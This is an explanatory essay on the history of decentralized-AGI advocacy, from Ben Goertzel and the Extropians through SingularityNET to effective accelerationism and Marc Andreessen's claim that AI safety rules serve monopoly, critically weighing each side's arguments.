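# Decentralized-AGI advocacy in crypto and effective accelerationism since 2022

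## Open and decentralized AGI before 2022

Decentralized AGI is the proposal that no single company or state should own or control artificial general intelligence (AGI), a computer system able to do most of the intellectual work that people can do. Since 2022, cryptocurrency projects, online advocates of faster technological progress and critics of the largest AI companies have all taken it up. They oppose centralization, the concentration of AI capability, or of authority over AI, in a few firms or governments. The proposal goes back to the transhumanists of the 1990s and 2000s, who hoped to use technology to overcome human biological limits, and above all to Ben Goertzel, an American mathematician who turned to AI research after his doctorate in 1989.

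Today's AI models consist mostly of weights, or parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. An open-weights model is one whose developer has published the weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run and modify it. A blockchain is a ledger shared by many computers. Each computer keeps a copy and checks new entries, which makes it hard for any one of them to rewrite the record. A token is a tradable unit on a blockchain. The AI projects in this debate use tokens to pay contributors, raise money or count votes.

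### What "decentralized" can mean

Advocates apply the word to at least five arrangements, and a project can have one of them without the rest.

| Layer | What decentralization means there | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer publishes the trained model, so anyone can make a fork: a separate copy that its holder runs and changes alone | The developer may keep the next model to itself |
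| Computing | The system trains or runs on many machines in many places | One owner may control the software on all of them |
| Ownership | Many people hold shares, tokens or other claims on the system | Small holders may have no say in decisions |
| Governance | Many people decide what the system does and how it changes | A few may hold most of the votes |
| Number of developers | Several rivals build comparable systems | Each rival may be a closed, tightly held company |

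Webmind, a program that Goertzel's company Intelligenesis built in the late 1990s, was meant to run on many organizations' machines while remaining one company's product. Goertzel's *WebMind* described it as network-based "business intelligence" software, written in Java, that would pose and answer questions about a firm's information. He imagined software of this kind running across tens of thousands of corporate networks. Intelligenesis marketed Webmind under its own trademark, and Goertzel chaired the board. A claim that an AGI is decentralized therefore can't be tested until it specifies which layer is decentralized, such as the hardware or the ownership of the software.

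### Extropian and cypherpunk roots

Much of the distrust of central authority in this tradition comes from the Extropians, a group of futurists centred in California. According to Goertzel's *The Extropian Creed* (2000), the philosopher Max More and his friend T. O. Morrow started the magazine *Extropy* in 1988 with a run of 50 copies. The group added an e-mail list in 1991, a conference in 1994 and a website in 1996. In *The Extropian Principles*, More (1998) used "extropy" to mean a system's intelligence, information, order, vitality and capacity to improve. The group's political principles favoured exchange over compulsion and "decentralization of power", and the great majority of members wanted to abolish or nearly abolish government.

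The Extropians objected to the state partly on practical grounds. More believed that governments were slowing research in crucial areas. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a young Extropian working on AI, argued that even well-meaning people do damage when they do not understand what they are trying to direct, and that governments are most prone to this at the leading edge of technology.

The cypherpunks, who gathered around a mailing list from 1992, came to a similar distrust through their concern for privacy. They expected freely available strong encryption to protect people from governments and companies better than any law could. Several people were active in both groups. Hal Finney, a programmer, wrote about electronic cash for *Extropy* in 1993, and in January 2009 he received the first Bitcoin payment from its pseudonymous inventor, Satoshi Nakamoto. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, published a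 design for digital money in 1998 that Nakamoto later cited. Both men also took part in the online discussions of AI risk that formed around Yudkowsky in the late 2000s.

Goertzel was close to these circles but not quite part of them. In a 2025 Cointelegraph interview, *In '93, it became clear to me AI should be decentralized*, he recalled exploring decentralized money with friends in the 1990s and dropping the idea because transactions would be too slow and expensive. In crypto.news' *SingularityNET's Dr. Ben Goertzel on AGI, crypto and the end of jobs*, he was asked whether he had been a cypherpunk and answered that AI had fascinated him long before the cypherpunks existed.

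A closer forerunner of today's token-funded AI networks was the work of Alexander "Sasha" Chislenko, a computer scientist and Extropian who had escaped from the Soviet Union and was a colleague of Goertzel's shortly before his death in 2000. Chislenko coined the word "hypereconomics" for an economy in which software agents make small payments for everything. An agent might pay another for advice about where to get advice, and a shopping agent might buy its owner both lettuce and lettuce futures. Scientists would earn money from a paper according to how much other scientists valued it. People and programs would rate one another's contributions and pay accordingly, with no authority directing them. Goertzel's later company, SingularityNET, put a market of AI agents on a blockchain. He had described Chislenko's idea in detail seventeen years earlier, though the similarity does not prove that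 one came from the other.

Goertzel did not accept Extropian politics. In his telling, Extropian writers took almost no interest in how people without money would fare, and he pictured despots selling air by the cubic metre. He wanted vigorous opposition to the alliance of transhumanism with libertarianism. The sociologist James Hughes adopted Goertzel's label for that alliance, "libertarian transhumanism", in IEET's *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*, an essay in favour of a democratic alternative. The Extropians feared the state, while Goertzel also feared private owners whom no state restrains. He told crypto.news that he was "more anarcho-socialist than libertarian", and in a December 2010 post on his blog, Multiverse According to Ben, he recalled an old scheme to divide society into many small groups, each running its own plot of land as it liked.

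### The claim to 1993

Goertzel now dates his view to the early 1990s. "In '93, '94, '95, it became clear to me AI should be decentralized," he told Cointelegraph. He said he wrote his first decentralized AI code the following year, in a beta version of Java. Sun publicly released Java in 1995, so the code probably dates from 1995 or 1996.

Goertzel's *The Emergence of Global Web Intelligence*, which appears to date from 1996, proposed that the World Wide Web could become a mind, with Web pages acting as neurons or clusters of neurons and links acting as synapses. His first reason was computing power. A workstation of the time could simulate a few hundred simplified neurons, while a brain has 100 billion or more. He argued that building one giant machine would not close the gap, because its chips would become outdated during construction. In his example, a team starts wiring together 100,000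 of the best chips in 1996 and takes three years. Because chip speed doubles about every eighteen months, the machine would equal only 25,000 of the best chips in 1999 and around 6,500 in 2002. The Web avoids this problem because its users keep replacing their computers. Heise's *From World-Wide Web to Global Brain*, a survey of such ideas, supports the date by listing Goertzel's "1996 proposal" for distributed cognition.

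This supports Goertzel's account on computing, but it does not show that he already thought nobody should own the result. His next step suggests otherwise. He founded an AI company in New York in 1997, and the title page of *Wild Computing* (Goertzel, 1999), written between March 1997 and March 1999, lists him as chairman and chief technology officer of Intelligenesis. His 2025 recollection also gives him little reason to have campaigned against centralization in those years. He said that the internet was decentralized then, so it seemed natural that AI would be too, and that he did not foresee companies such as Google, Facebook and Tencent building "huge centralized mirrors" of it. The closest he comes to an early political statement is a joke about running for president in 1995 for a "decentralization party", which he recalled for crypto.news. The evidence that he held the political view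 in 1993 is his own memory, which documents from the next few years neither confirm nor refute.

### Whether a small group should build it

Other transhumanists started from the same expectations and reached the opposite conclusion. Around 2000 Yudkowsky was designing a "seed AI", a modest program that could make itself progressively smarter by rewriting its own code. He thought a "hard takeoff" most likely, in which such a program goes from near-human to superhuman intelligence within hours or minutes. If that is right, the first system to get there determines the future before anyone can correct it, so the outcome depends on whether its builders have given it a lasting concern for human beings, which Yudkowsky named "Friendly AI". On this view, a crowd of contributors helps little with that problem, and published code gives careless people a head start. Goertzel has read Yudkowsky as holding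 that a small elite might do best to develop advanced AI in secret, and has found the same view, less openly expressed, in the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Much of the disagreement is about speed, because openness has more to offer if AGI improves over years, giving outsiders time to find its faults, than if it improves overnight.

In *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, Goertzel (2004) himself took the small-group option seriously. He weighed two futures under the slogans "AI Buddha" and "AI Big Brother". In the first, people build an AGI that values happiness, growth and choice, and let it rewrite itself into something vastly more intelligent than they are. In the second, they build a "Singularity Steward", an AGI somewhat smarter than humans and stable by design, which watches the whole world and stops anyone from developing technology that could destroy it. He thought the steward might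 have to scan people's brains for dangerous plans. One of the two ways he saw to create it was through "a relatively small group of individuals" with good aims, perhaps an international team of scientists or a group inside the United Nations or a national government.

The steward option is close to the opposite of decentralized development, since the steward would exist partly to suppress rival developers. On governance, though, the 2004 essay leans towards sharing power. Goertzel disliked this option but granted that it might prove the best one. He worried that a particular power bloc would most likely build such a system for its own ends. He would have let the steward move towards superintelligence only if the vast majority of people agreed, and he suggested building it as a "global brain" that draws together everyone's thoughts. He considered lying to the public about the risks, or going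 ahead against its will, but rejected both in favour of persuasion. He also opposed leaving the choice of the AGI's ethics to one person or a "tiny research team". In 2004 he was firm about the need for consent but had not settled on the view that AGI should have many builders or no owner.

### OpenCog and the case for open development

Goertzel's focus shifted from consent to openness with OpenCog, an open-source AGI project he launched in 2008 using code from the engine that his company Novamente had been developing. OpenCog published software, a framework in which several kinds of learning and reasoning were to work together, whereas the later debate concerns published weights. Goertzel remained involved in private firms. Dambrot (2011), in *Dr. Ben Goertzel on Artificial General Intelligence, Transhumanism and Open Source*, introduced him as chief executive of Novamente and of a bioinformatics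 company, leader of OpenCog and chairman of Humanity+, a transhumanist association. He was also an adviser to the Singularity Institute, which had grown out of Yudkowsky's mailing list.

Goertzel made his fullest early argument for openness in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (Goertzel and Pitt, 2012), written with a colleague at Novamente. The paper compared a closed approach, in which a select group builds AGI in a secret installation, with an open approach modeled on Linux, the operating system that volunteers around the world improve. Goertzel and Pitt thought the open approach "probably preferable", but they acknowledged that their reasons were qualitative and did not claim to prove their case.

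Goertzel and Pitt favoured open AGI development partly because they were strongly sceptical of self-appointed elites who claim to know what is best for everyone, "even if they are genuine saints". Another reason came from software practice, where many readers catch mistakes that a few miss. Theorists outside a closed project can debate friendly AI in general, but they cannot find the specific flaw in a design they have never seen. Goertzel and Pitt also doubted that secrecy protects anyone for long. Someone may subvert the leadership of a closed group, an outside power may seize the work by force, or a member may defect for money, power or a grudge.

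One objection to all this was the malicious fork, in which a terrorist group, or anyone else with bad intentions, copies the public code and privately turns it into something destructive. The two took the danger seriously, but observed that the many existing terrorist groups made little use of the knowledge already openly available about many dangerous technologies, because people who join such groups tend not to be able to turn published science into working machines. They added that nobody could quantify this effect. Their answer relies on engineering skill staying scarce among people with bad intentions, but a capable AGI would supply that skill, a problem they did not address there.

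Their arguments about government anticipated much of the later dispute over regulation. They considered whether states could ban AGI research before or after an "AGI Sputnik moment", an achievement that makes it plain to the public that human-level AGI is possible. After such a moment, they expected some nations to continue the research for its economic benefits while others negotiated. Foreign governments can detect the traces of a nuclear test, but a secret AGI project leaves few. A ban that some nations evaded could be worse than none, because it would give the lead to "rogue nations" with less concern for ethics. Before such a moment, regulators would have to distinguish AGI from ordinary AI, but a workshop of a dozen AGI experts had recently tried to devise tests of progress towards AGI without reaching a definitive conclusion.

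Goertzel and Pitt granted that a superhuman system could wipe out humanity and thought no method could guarantee that it wouldn't. Their nine proposals aimed to improve the odds. One was to keep the early stages of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI, slow and full of human involvement. Another was to build consensus among people with divergent views. Goertzel's model for this was a "blend" of values, which is fair only if each party agrees that it preserves enough of that party's essential values. The last was to develop advanced AGI "sooner not later". They reasoned that computing power would keep growing, and that if careful researchers waited, people with little interest in ethics could eventually reach AGI by brute force.

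### SingularityNET and the token sale

In 2017 Goertzel and several partners launched SingularityNET, a marketplace on the Ethereum blockchain where developers sell AI services to customers, including other AI programs. That December it sold its own token, named AGI, and raised about $36 million. The token has since merged with those of other crypto projects.

The sale added a way to give contributors a financial stake, which OpenCog had lacked. Open-source code lets people see and copy the work, but a token is also something they can spend, sell or, where the rules allow, vote with. Selling tokens also lets a project raise money from the public instead of depending on a few investors. But anyone with enough money can buy tokens in bulk, so a sale does not by itself spread ownership or votes, and the organization that issues the token may keep making the decisions. A biography of Goertzel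 published in 2019 by the Milken Institute, an American think tank, describes SingularityNET both as a "decentralized AI network" and as a "blockchain-based AI platform company", with Goertzel as its chief executive. At that time he also chaired the OpenCog Foundation, the Decentralized AI Alliance and Humanity+.

Goertzel argued explicitly against ownership in *The crusade against the oligopolies*, an essay for the London newspaper *City AM*. He described SingularityNET as a network "that nobody owns and controls" and wanted thinking machines under the democratic control of a vast number of people. The essay probably dates from about 2022, because it places the futurist Ray Kurzweil's move to Google, which happened in December 2012, "a decade ago". It is evidence of Goertzel's views by the time the wider movement began, not in the 1990s.

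Goertzel took his explanation of why this was necessary from Per Molander's book *The Anatomy of Inequality*. In Molander's model, players bet against one another repeatedly. A richer player can accept a risky but favourable bet that a poorer player has to refuse, and so does slightly better on average. The winnings add to the richer player's advantage, and after enough rounds one player owns nearly everything, though nobody has cheated. Goertzel thought this explained much of how a few advertising companies had come to dominate AI research, and that corruption and regulatory capture, where rules come to serve the firms they should restrain, had made matters worse. He proposed starting new games with new kinds of money, in which the incumbents' lead would count for less.

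Molander's model gives no reason to expect the new games to end differently, and Goertzel's own example suggests that they may not. He complained in the same essay that a few cryptocurrencies with inferior technology, controlled by a fairly small number of parties, had captured the vast majority of the market's value. He wrote that decentralization was only the absence of centralization and could work better or worse depending on many factors. In his view, a decentralized organization could still have central points of decision, as long as none became permanent. He also reported from experience that token models rarely seemed to work out as expected.

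## Effective accelerationism and its case against central control, 2022–2023

Effective accelerationism, usually shortened to e/acc and pronounced "ee-ack", is a movement that a few pseudonymous Twitter users started in 2022, around the time Goertzel was calling for AI that nobody owns. Its supporters want faster technological progress, above all in AI, and like Goertzel they oppose central control of it. Goertzel had defended open AGI with arguments about fairness and about how programmers find mistakes, while the founders of e/acc argued from thermodynamics and evolutionary theory.

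### The founders

According to *Tech Strikes Back* in The New Atlantis, an account named Beff Jezos, a play on the Amazon founder Jeff Bezos, announced effective accelerationism on Twitter in May 2022. That month it published a newsletter with three other pseudonymous accounts, bayeslord, zestular and creatine_cycle. The founders combined the names of two older movements, effective altruism and accelerationism, partly to mock the first. Effective altruists use evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good, and many of them see advanced AI as a threat to human survival. Accelerationists, whose best-known thinker is the British philosopher Nick Land, think people should intensify capitalism and technological change instead of restraining them.

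Beff Jezos and bayeslord told the story of effective accelerationism's origins in a live audio conversation on Twitter in March 2023, which survives as a rough typed transcript, *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca*. They had met in similar audio rooms, talking to 5 to 20 people at three or four in the morning. They bonded over their dislike of effective altruists and of AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI from causing harm. According to bayeslord, they put a joke label on beliefs that many people already held. They kept the principles short, which gave critics less to attack. Beff Jezos wanted to cheer up talented friends who had despaired of the future after reading warnings about AI.

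The label spread through Silicon Valley in 2023. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, head of the startup accelerator Y Combinator, both added "e/acc" to their profiles. Andreessen took part in the March conversation, and his essays that year brought the case against AI regulation to a wider public.

In December 2023 *Forbes* identified Beff Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist, while Bayeslord stayed anonymous. Mollman (2023), in *Jeff Bezos and Elon Musk are shaping our future in outer space*, described Verdon as a former quantum computing engineer at Google and the founder of Extropic, an AI hardware startup. Later that month, in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, Verdon said that reporters had compared his voice in recorded talks with the voice in the audio rooms, searched company filings and contacted his investors. He said he had started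 the account to try out ideas without having to answer for them under his own name.

Verdon's identification revealed a commercial interest in the argument. He had complained that AI depends on a few chip suppliers, and his company Extropic, which had just announced $14.1 million in funding, was developing a rival kind of computer. In *Effective obfuscation*, published in Citation Needed, the critic Molly White called both effective altruism and e/acc a thin philosophical veneer over the industry's old impulses. But motives do not determine whether an argument is sound, and the founders had published their argument in some detail.

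### From thermodynamics to capitalism

The fullest early statement is *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a list of short points on Beff Jezos's Substack newsletter. According to Studio Dirt, the movement's main texts there date back to July 2022. Verdon has said he wrote the movement's manifesto with bayeslord.

The founders begin with the physicist Jeremy England's theory of dissipative adaptation, which proposes that matter with a steady supply of outside energy tends to rearrange itself in ways that absorb more of that energy and release it as heat. Free energy is energy available to do work, and entropy is, roughly, a measure of how many microscopic arrangements a system could have. The founders conclude that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into entropy. In their view, life replicates because two organisms consume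 more free energy than one, evolution is a special case of the same tendency, and intelligence is a faster version of it, since a thinking animal can find new resources within its own lifetime.

The founders then apply the idea to society. They describe states and companies as "meta-organisms", made up of many people and competing for resources. In their view, markets send money to the ones that are useful to civilization as a whole, which makes capitalism a form of intelligence, an idea they also found in Land. They conclude that people should help this process along and let it find uses for each new technology, which they call following the "will of the universe". They expect this to lead to larger and smarter civilizations, and eventually to minds that no longer need biological bodies.

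The word "exponentially" has a basis in real physics. The founders cite a "Jarzynski-Crooks fluctuation dissipation theorem", which combines the names of three separate results. One of these, the Crooks fluctuation theorem, relates the entropy a process produces to how much more likely it is to run forwards than in reverse. If a microscopic process raises total entropy by 10 units, measured in multiples of Boltzmann's constant, it is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely to run forwards as to run exactly in reverse. The theorem does not rank two different futures, because their probabilities also depend on how easily the system can reach each of them. Releasing heat also does not make something intelligent, since a forest fire releases a great deal of heat without learning anything.

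A more basic problem is that a physical tendency gives nobody a reason to want its result. A reader illustrated this in a comment under the founders' text, imagining a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because her decaying body would return nutrients to the ecosystem. Verdon told the Lex Fridman Podcast that thermodynamics is like gravity, which people have to obey whether or not they believe in it. But if growth were inevitable in that way, it wouldn't need a movement to promote it. If people can slow AI down, as e/acc's supporters fear, then physics doesn't settle the choice, and the founders need some other reason for choosing growth.

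Verdon proposed energy as a measure of civilization's progress. He thought it was harder to manipulate than happiness, which someone might maximize by scrolling through videos forever. But a country could double its energy use by burning gas in an empty field. Energy can measure progress only if people use it for things they value, and what they value cannot be derived from physics.

### Variance and the failure of control

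The case against central control does not depend on the physics. The founders argue that regulators rely on simple models of chaotic systems, so small errors in their information grow into large errors in their predictions. In their view, total surveillance would not solve this, because officials would still have to reduce what they saw to rules that people can understand. They also argue that information degrades as it passes up a hierarchy, and that corruption at the top affects everyone below. Much of this resembles the economist Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument that no central planner can gather the knowledge scattered among millions of people.

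The founders also argue that regulators suppress variance, the degree to which members of a population differ, because a uniform system is easier to control, and that such a system adapts poorly. In March 2023 Verdon gave the response to COVID-19 as an example, saying that China imposed one policy while American states tried several and learned from the results. He gave no figures, and the United States recorded more deaths per person than most other rich countries.

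The founders turned to the biologist Ronald Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection for a general proof. In their version, average fitness rises at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness, where fitness means the average number of surviving offspring. Suppose half a population has fitness 1.0, the other half has 1.2, and offspring inherit their parents' fitness exactly. In the next generation, the fitter type makes up 1.2 ÷ 2.2 of the population, or about 54.5%, and the mean rises from 1.10 to about 1.109. The gain equals the variance, 0.01, divided by the original mean.

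| Starting population | Mean | Variance | Mean one generation later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone at 1.1 | 1.10 | 0 | 1.10 |
| Half at 1.0, half at 1.2 | 1.10 | 0.01 | 1.109 |
| Half at 0.9, half at 1.3 | 1.10 | 0.04 | 1.136 |

Under Fisher's theorem, a population with four times the inherited variance in fitness improves four times as fast through selection, and one with no such variance does not improve. The theorem covers only the change that selection causes, so average fitness can still fall if the environment worsens.

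Selection also uses up the variance it depends on. In the middle row of the table, the fitter type makes up more than 99% of the population after 26 generations, and improvement almost stops. New variation has to come from elsewhere, such as mutation in biology or new companies in a market. A competitive market left alone may therefore end with one dominant firm, which is the outcome the founders say they oppose. The theorem supports variety, which is different from supporting the absence of regulation, because rules can reduce variety or preserve it. A costly licence to train AI models would probably reduce the number of developers, while a competition authority that blocks a merger preserves it.

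Fitness also differs from value. The theorem would apply just as well to a population of viruses, in which the most contagious strain comes to dominate. In a market, the equivalent of fitness is the ability to attract money, and a company can do that by selling something addictive or by polluting without compensating the people it harms. Verdon answers that customers will not buy unreliable AI, and that whoever deploys a system should be liable for the harm it does. He compared the process to the domestication of wolves, since people keep running the models that are useful to them. He has also said that he would support AI safety work if nobody were doing it. Buyers have good reason to avoid a product that fails them, but much less reason to avoid one that works for them and harms strangers. Liability would help only if courts can trace the harm and the company can pay for it.

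Selection also needs survivors. Competitors can learn from a company's bankruptcy, but an accident that killed everyone would leave nobody to learn from it. If, for illustration, each AI project had an independent 0.1% chance per year of causing such an accident, the yearly risk would be about 9.5% with 100 projects and about 63% with 1,000. Verdon accepted in March 2023 that more variance brings more potential for bad outcomes as well as good ones. The theorem does not help him, because it describes how quickly an average improves and assumes that there will be a next generation.

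His better reply was that concentrated power can also cause a disaster. He wanted control of AI spread out the way quantum computing engineers spread each piece of information over many components, so that no single fault destroys it. He cited November 2023 as a warning, when a few board members dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and nearly brought the company down. But in the same interview he explained that adding components helps only if each one is good enough. Otherwise, every addition introduces more errors than it removes. If AI developers are like those components, their number matters less than how careful each one is and whether one developer's failure stays contained.

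Verdon declined to estimate the chance that AI will kill most people, saying the world is too chaotic for anyone to calculate it. He nevertheless judged authoritarian control of AI to be much more likely than the disasters his opponents describe. History gives this judgment some support, since dictatorships have existed and hostile superhuman machines have not. But if the world is too chaotic to forecast one of these outcomes, forecasts of the other are less reliable too.

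### The panopticon and the leaked weights

Bayeslord traced the founders' fear of authoritarian control to "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", a 2019 paper by Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whom Goertzel had accused of favouring a secretive elite. He and Verdon had discussed the paper in January 2022, four months before they launched the movement. By his account, Bostrom recommended a world government with predictive policing and a global panopticon that would keep everyone under constant surveillance. Bayeslord said that such a system had begun to look plausible after the COVID-19 restrictions. He was also alarmed by the growing political influence of Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire who was then a leading funder of effective altruism.

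Bayeslord admitted that he was paraphrasing Bostrom very loosely. Bostrom argued that if research produced a technology that made mass destruction cheap and easy for small groups, preventing disaster would require extremely effective policing and global governance. Bayeslord left out the condition, which made the conclusion easier to dismiss. Someone who rejects the panopticon still has to say what people should do if such a technology appears. Goertzel's reluctant answer in 2004 was the Singularity Steward.

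Verdon objected to surveillance on the grounds that the pursuit of safety has no natural stopping point. A government that has made society 99.99% safe can always demand more access to make it 99.999% safe. This is a strong argument against treating safety as absolute, but a weaker one against narrower measures, such as outside audits of the largest AI developers, which do not involve watching the public. When Fridman asked about such audits, Verdon said he expected independent auditing firms to appear without government help, because customers would want proof that a product was reliable.

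The other main subject in March 2023 was LLaMA, a language model that Meta released to approved researchers in late February. Within about a week, someone posted its weights on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Amjad Masad, head of the software company Replit, was delighted by the leak and wanted more. He thought nobody could restrict AI once people could copy it this way.

Andreessen asked what difference the LLaMA leak would make over the next year, and bayeslord welcomed it as a help to defenders. If companies keep powerful models on their own servers and everyone else has weak ones, bayeslord argued, a criminal who builds a comparable model gains a large advantage, but if capable models spread gradually, banks, hospitals and ordinary people can adapt. The argument works best when defenders adapt about as quickly as attackers. He offered no evidence that they would, and he was unsure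 how much LLaMA would add to what people already had.

Verdon treated the search for better AI as an evolutionary process. He said millions of teams trying different designs would eventually beat 200 researchers in San Francisco. He also expected models trained on companies' private data to gain ground on general ones, because the large laboratories would run out of text to collect from the internet. Verdon granted that organizations with giant supercomputers had the advantage for the time being, and his fellow founder bayeslord said that AI would become more centralized over the next couple of years if larger models kept improving.

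The leak decentralized only the weights. Meta had still trained the model alone, and the people who downloaded it could adapt it but could not produce its successor. Verdon recognized this limit and wanted more people to own computing power. He worried that the supply chain depended on Nvidia, which designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese factories that make them, and ASML, the Dutch company whose machines those factories need. He thought that whoever controlled any one of these would in effect control AI.

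Verdon also wanted many rival developers, and he took the emergence of Anthropic, xAI and the French company Mistral alongside OpenAI as a sign that competition was working. When Fridman asked what would happen if one company suddenly pulled far ahead, Verdon replied that he did not believe in a fast takeoff. He expected steady exponential growth, slowed by the resources needed to learn about the physical world. Goertzel and Yudkowsky had also disagreed about the speed of takeoff, and e/acc's confidence in competition depends just as heavily on that question.

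### Inherited or reinvented?

E/acc resembles the older transhumanist argument, but the evidence that they share a culture is stronger than the evidence that e/acc came directly from that argument.

Some of the evidence that e/acc descends from transhumanism comes from Verdon himself. In March 2023 he described his earlier outlook as having a "cosmic posthumanist/transhumanist bent", and his company's name echoes the Extropians' term "extropy". The person who transcribed the March conversation used the transcript to advertise hplusroadmap, an online group whose name contains the usual abbreviation for transhumanism. This shows that transhumanists were paying attention to e/acc, but not that they inspired it.

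A broader case comes from the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres, who coined the acronym TESCREAL in 2023. Gebru's research institute, DAIR, explains in *TESCREAL* that the letters stand for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalist ideology, effective altruism and longtermism. Singularitarians expect machines to surpass human intelligence and transform the world, and longtermists give great moral weight to the distant future. Gebru and Torres argue that the ideas behind much of the effort to build AGI are rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. Goertzel is linked to the list through cosmism, having published *A Cosmist Manifesto* in 2010. Torres later described e/acc as an extension of the TESCREAL ideologies, with deep roots in transhumanism and Extropianism.

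The thesis helps explain why e/acc's supporters, like the Extropians, dream of spreading intelligence through the universe. It cannot explain their opposition to central control, because the bundle includes people on both sides of that question, such as Yudkowsky and Goertzel, as well as the effective altruists, whom e/acc arose to oppose. Gebru and Torres themselves accuse the people building AGI of centralizing power while talking about "safety", and Verdon similarly told Fridman that safety is "the perfect cover" for centralizing power. But Gebru and Torres want researchers to abandon AGI for systems with defined tasks, whereas Verdon wants AI to advance faster, and Gebru called e/acc's founders "absolutely bonkers" when they launched the movement. Since critics with such different views reached the same suspicion, e/acc could have reached it without learning it from Goertzel.

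The founders also distinguished e/acc from transhumanism. In 2022 they wrote that e/acc has no particular allegiance to biological life, "in contrast to transhumanism", and that treating transhumanism as the only moral path is too centred on humans. Some of them called themselves post-humanists. Many transhumanists also hoped to leave biology behind, which weakens the contrast. A clearer difference is over death. Many Extropians wanted to live forever, but Verdon told Fridman that he was "for death", because a system whose members never die stops adapting. He still wanted longer lives and bigger brains.

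*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* credits England for the physics, Land for the idea of capitalism as intelligence, and bayeslord and an earlier writer called Swarthy for other e/acc posts. It also praises the "network state" of Balaji Srinivasan, a technology investor and former Coinbase executive who proposed that online communities could grow into new countries. The founders hoped that many such states would compete for members and money until a few good forms of government emerged. This was the closest they came to cryptocurrency, and they did not propose a token of their own. Neither their text nor the March 2023 transcript names Goertzel or the Extropians, or records any contact between Goertzel and the founders. This is only weak evidence against influence, since people often absorb ideas without knowing their source.

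Transhumanist ideas may have reached e/acc partly through its opponents. Yudkowsky, a former Extropian, drew a community to the website LessWrong with his writing on AI risk, and e/acc's founders defined themselves against what they read there. They would have encountered the expectation of superhuman machines in Yudkowsky's work even if they had never heard of Goertzel.

The e/acc founders' case overlaps with the one Goertzel and Pitt made in 2012, since both distrust elites and closed projects. But Goertzel and Pitt took the risk of extinction seriously enough to want AI's self-improvement to start slowly, while the e/acc founders thought slowing down was the greater danger. The two sides also disagree about wealth. Goertzel wanted democratic control of AI, whereas Verdon, as Mollman reported, compared billionaires' fortunes to "proof-of-stake voting", a method some blockchains use to approve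 new entries that gives more say to those who commit more tokens. He thought billionaires had earned that influence by investing well, so he was not troubled by a future in which a few of them direct much of the world's investment, as long as they kept competing.

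## The charge that AI safety serves monopoly, 2023–2024

Verdon called AI safety a cover for centralizing power, but he did not explain in much detail how safety would lead to centralization. Other writers explained this in 2023, and their accusation reached far more people than e/acc's ideas about physics did.

The argument is roughly that frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, warn that AI could wipe out humanity, and governments respond with licences or with special duties for any model above a certain size. Compliance would take lawyers, auditors and paperwork, which a company worth billions can afford and a startup cannot. Small developers would drop out, leaving AI under the control of a few companies and the officials who supervise them.

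Marc Andreessen, the venture capitalist who had joined e/acc's founders in their March 2023 conversation, made the arguments about motive and compliance costs. Jeremy Howard, an Australian AI researcher and co-founder of fast.ai, which offers free machine learning courses, argued that safety rules for models would cut off public access and that unequal access is dangerous. Verdon later took up a private right to AI as a possible remedy. In 2024, a Californian bill on large models tested most of these claims.

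### Licences and bootleggers

On 16 May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke the licences of companies that broke safety standards. He added that the rules should not hold back smaller companies or open-source projects. Two weeks later he and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

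In *Why AI Will Save the World*, published that June, Andreessen (2023) divided people calling for AI rules into "Baptists" and "bootleggers". The economist Bruce Yandle coined the pairing in 1983 to describe how bans on Sunday alcohol sales served both Baptists, who disapproved of drink, and bootleggers, who faced no legal competition that day. Andreessen applied it to Prohibition in the 1920s and then to AI, where the Baptists sincerely believe that AI threatens humanity and the bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation created "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" protected from startups and open-source rivals. He thought the bootleggers usually win, because they know exactly what they want and the Baptists are naive.

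Fortune (2023) quoted his podcast description of the barrier, in which an AI company would need "fleets of lawyers and policy-affairs people", former officials on the payroll and long compliance checklists. Such costs do weigh more heavily on small companies. A compliance bill of $5 million a year is 0.05% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion, and half of revenue for one that takes in $10 million. But a law has this effect only if it applies to the small company.

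His main evidence was the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis. Reformers wanted to end the problem of "too big to fail" banks, and the same banks are now much larger. But several of them had grown by absorbing failing rivals before the law passed, and the big banks lobbied hard against much of it. They may have bent its details to their advantage later, but that is a weaker claim than saying they wanted the law to protect them.

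The analogy concerns who might profit from a rule, and Andreessen admitted that the Baptists can be right even when others profit. He therefore argued separately that AI will not decide to kill anyone, because it is mathematics and code, has no goals, and is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. This does not answer the people he was criticizing, most of whom never claimed that AI would come alive. A chess program is not alive either, but it still works towards beating its opponent. These people worry that a far more capable system could work towards something its makers did not intend.

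He did accept that AI will help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments do harm. His answer was to enforce existing laws and use AI for cyberdefence and biological defence. He thought stopping AI from spreading would require a world government that monitored every computer. He wanted big companies and startups to build as fast as they could, with no regulatory barriers to open source "whatsoever" and no protection for incumbents. He also called Chinese dominance the greatest risk of all, which is hard to reconcile with his support for open source, since anyone who publishes a model's weights gives them to China too.

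In October, Andreessen (2023) restated the case as a creed in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which lists Beff Jezos and bayeslord first among its "patron saints". He also argued that slowing AI causes deaths that it would have prevented, and he called those deaths a form of murder. His list of enemies included "regulatory capture, monopolies, cartels", and he blamed ideas such as existential risk and tech ethics for demoralizing society.

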